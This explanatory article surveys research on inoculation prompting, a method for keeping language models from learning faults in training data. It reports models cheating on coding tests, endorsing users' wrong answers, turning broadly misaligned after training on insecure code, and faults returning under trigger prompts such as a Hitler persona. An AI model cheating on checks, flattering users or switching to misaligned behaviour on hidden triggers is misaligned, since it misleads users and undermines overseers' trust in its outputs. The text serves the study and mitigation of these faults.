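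The effect can be very specific. When the added instruction asked Gemma to praise the user, the trained model gave less praise but still endorsed wrong solutions. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the data instead included an instruction to capitalize, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

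They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this broader misbehavior. But the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, perhaps because it described malice in general rather than insecure code.

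Later tests measured the effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the method cut emergent misalignment from cheating by 75–90% in its production reinforcement learning.

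### Why a request could weaken a fault

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behavior less surprising. If the model already expects to cheat because the prompt tells it to, the example gives it little reason to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea through the reward that the training signal implies for a response *y* to a prompt *x*:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β · log [ *q*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*, *C*) ]

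This leaves out a term that is the same for every response. Here *q* is the probability of the response under the training signal, π₀ is its probability under the original model in context *C*, and β is a constant. Suppose *q* is 60% for a cheating answer. If the original model gives that answer 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt, the logarithm of *q*/π₀ is log 60, or about 4.1. If it gives that answer 50% of the time when told to cheat, the logarithm is log 1.2, or about 0.18. The request therefore removes about 96% of the pressure to learn cheating.

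Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for the resulting default:

default after = default before + *k* · (level in the data − level on request before)

The last term is how much the untrained model shows the fault when the instruction asks for it. The factor *k* is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose that a model cheats 5% of the time by default, the training data would bring it to 90%, and *k* is 1:

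| Instruction during training | Cheating on request before training | Default after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Mild | 30% | 65% |
| Strong | 80% | 15% |
| Extreme | 95% | 0% |

The formula assumes that after training, the model always cheats at the rate in the data when the instruction is present. Both of the original expectations therefore hold with the strong instruction: cheating on request rises from 80% to 90%, and cheating by default ends at 15% instead of 90%.

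In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was close to 1 for a range of traits. Instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training also tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. But the instructions worked on the Python problems even though none of them made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

The formula also predicts that an instruction that brings out a wanted trait along with the unwanted one will weaken the learning of both. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on data that was both playful and empathetic, with an instruction to be playful, the model failed to learn empathy as well.

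A member of the *Inoculation prompting* project wrote in an online discussion of the paper that the original theory was about matching the instruction to the behavior. The member now thinks the method works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data. If so, the best instruction may exaggerate the fault. A hindsight relabeler should never do this, because its labels have to be true.

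### What the method costs

Inoculation can make a model more obedient to bad requests. After training on cheating code with the added instruction, Qwen 2.5 7B cheated more when told to than a version trained without the instruction. It also complied more often with harmful requests in general. These results came from single training runs, and Wichers and colleagues found no increase in harmful compliance in the other models they tested for it. In the Reddit setting, by contrast, the inoculated model was less insulting when asked to be mean.

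Preliminary experiments on the Python and Reddit tasks suggested that the protection weakens as training continues. Wichers and colleagues think the model may gradually lose its original understanding of the instruction.

Someone also has to know about the fault in advance. Mallen, a co-author of the paper, notes that fine-tuning on existing examples requires a specific description of the fault, whereas general instructions work well in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own attempts. A likely reason is that the model misbehaves in whatever way the general instruction suggests to it, so the instruction already accounts for that behavior.

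A model can also lose a fault without learning the right behavior. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* revisited the greatest-common-divisor task with a benchmark designed to rule out shortcuts. A good model has to reject the user's wrong answer and give the correct one, and inoculation rarely produced this behavior.

### The fault returns under other prompts

Tan and colleagues had noticed that some prompts could bring back the suppressed behavior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in detail in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions, such as one about a favorite composer, with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. They mixed these with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model often gave its name as Hitler when a question used the same format as the 90 examples. The inoculation instruction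 was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on bad advice under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. These are the rates of unwanted answers in both studies:

| Unwanted answer | Not inoculated, no added prompt | Inoculated, no added prompt | Inoculated, training instruction present |
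|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its name as Hitler (GPT-4.1) | 31% | Near 0% in most runs | Near 100% |
| Other misaligned answers, same experiment | 11% | 6% | 13% |
| Misaligned answers (Qwen 2.5 7B) | – | 1.2% | 48.1% |

Harmless prompts can also trigger bad behavior, which is more worrying than the expected bad behavior from a model told to be malicious. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought out the Hitler persona in up to 90% of answers in some training runs and in no answers in others. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it out, although it means the opposite of the training instruction. After inoculated training on insecure code, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers that the same prompt didn't produce in the original model.

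Generating the training answers with the model itself reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation instruction later triggered misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if the model had generated the training data itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered any misaligned answers when the model was trained on its own data. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers without eliminating them.

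A developer can't easily find the triggers by looking for similar wording. Kwon and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal activity under each test prompt was to its average activity under the inoculated training prompts. In the 7B model, this similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. For a model inoculated against capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. These correlations don't prove that the internal similarity causes the behavior to return.

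Replacing the English instruction with an invented word doesn't necessarily help. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts that resembled the training instructions raised a misalignment score from 0.21 to as high as 0.51. Negated versions of the instruction often still triggered the behavior.

### Losing traits that the designer wanted

Part of the apparent benefit may come simply from starting every training example with the same sentence. The model may tie everything it learns to that sentence, including what the designer wanted it to learn. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this effect in seven setups. In most of them, even irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey, suppressed some of the learned traits. Occasionally they worked as well as real inoculation.

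In one test, the training answers were in French and playful, and the designer wanted the model to learn only the French. A fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both traits. Thousands of rewordings of the instruction restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. But in most of the other setups, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

Each result came from a single training run, and one setup was inconclusive. Riché and Warncke don't think the simpler effect explains everything, and other evidence supports them. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that instructions describing the fault reduced misalignment more than placebo instructions did. Some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present at test time, unlike in the studies where the instruction brought the fault back.

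### A clean subset and a removable adapter

When every example includes the request, none shows the model what to do without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) address this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* by including a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the fault. In their main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean. They repeated these examples to make up a quarter of the training and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the fault. The remaining examples kept the inoculation instruction.

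Across six combinations of model and traits, this made the fault less frequent under prompts that didn't request it, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did. Mistakenly treating faulty examples as clean made the fault appear much more often, while inoculating clean examples did little harm, so it is safer to inoculate doubtful ones.

The models could still misbehave when asked. To weaken this ability, the team replaced up to half of the faulty responses paired with the inoculation instruction with clean ones, and the fault became less common roughly in proportion. They also trained models to show the fault mainly when the prompt included a password, which a developer could strip from users' messages.

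Riché and colleagues use a different remedy, which puts the fault in a removable part of the model:

1. They train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, on examples of the fault alone.
2. They attach this adapter, freeze it and train a second adapter on data that contains both the fault and the wanted trait.
3. They discard the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

The first adapter already produces the fault, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. This also works for faults that a prompt can't bring out. For example, a model with safety training may refuse to write hate speech when instructed to, which makes the instruction useless for inoculation.

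In three setups where ordinary inoculation created accidental triggers, Riché and colleagues found no new ones with the basic adapter method. They also found none in an automated search for harmful prompts, but they consider this weak evidence. The basic method retained less of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did. Versions that adjusted the adapter's strength retained more but had more accidental triggers. The results varied so much across nine setups that the size of the overall advantage is uncertain.

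Removing a component used in training doesn't guarantee that the unwanted behavior is gone. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained with a new token that they removed before deployment. They found that the model keeps the behavior, but users can't enter the token that triggers it. Their method reduced cheating but failed on sycophancy and harassment.

### Filter, relabel or penalize

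A designer with a bad attempt can discard it, train on it under a label that names the fault, or train against it. Each choice leaves the model with a different default and a different ability on request:

| Treatment | Default | Ability on request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out | The attempt adds no fault | The attempt adds none | Everything useful in the attempt is lost |
| Relabel, naming the fault | Usually less of the fault than under the ordinary label | Remains, and may grow | Other prompts can bring the fault back |
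| Penalize | Less of the fault, if the penalty hits the right actions | Can also fall | Sound parts of the attempt may suffer |

Filtering discards most of the data when most attempts mix good and bad behavior. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained only on the 5% of attempts that were clean, the models learned much less of the wanted trait. Training longer on those examples helped, but answer quality dropped sharply.

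Penalties can do broader damage. *Unlikelihood* training, a common one, lowers the probability of each word in a bad answer, including words that were fine. In Liu and colleagues' tests, people preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries to those of a model trained with this penalty by 61.7% to 21.4%, a wider margin than over the model with no fine-tuning (57.5% to 19.9%). Penalties worked better in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, where simulated agents learned to stay out of a danger zone, although the designer had marked the zone in advance.

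Suppose a robot puts a mug on the table and breaks a vase on the way. If this attempt is labeled "put the mug on the table", cloning it teaches the robot to break vases as part of an ordinary request. Adding "and knock over the vase" to the label might teach it to do so only when asked. Nobody in these studies tested this on a robot. The nearest evidence is from Chan and colleagues' grid world, where agents that also trained on labels such as "Reach red lava" got better at reaching the goals people wanted. But the robot would then know how to knock over a vase on request, and if it generalized as the language models did, "don't knock over the vase" might also make it do so.
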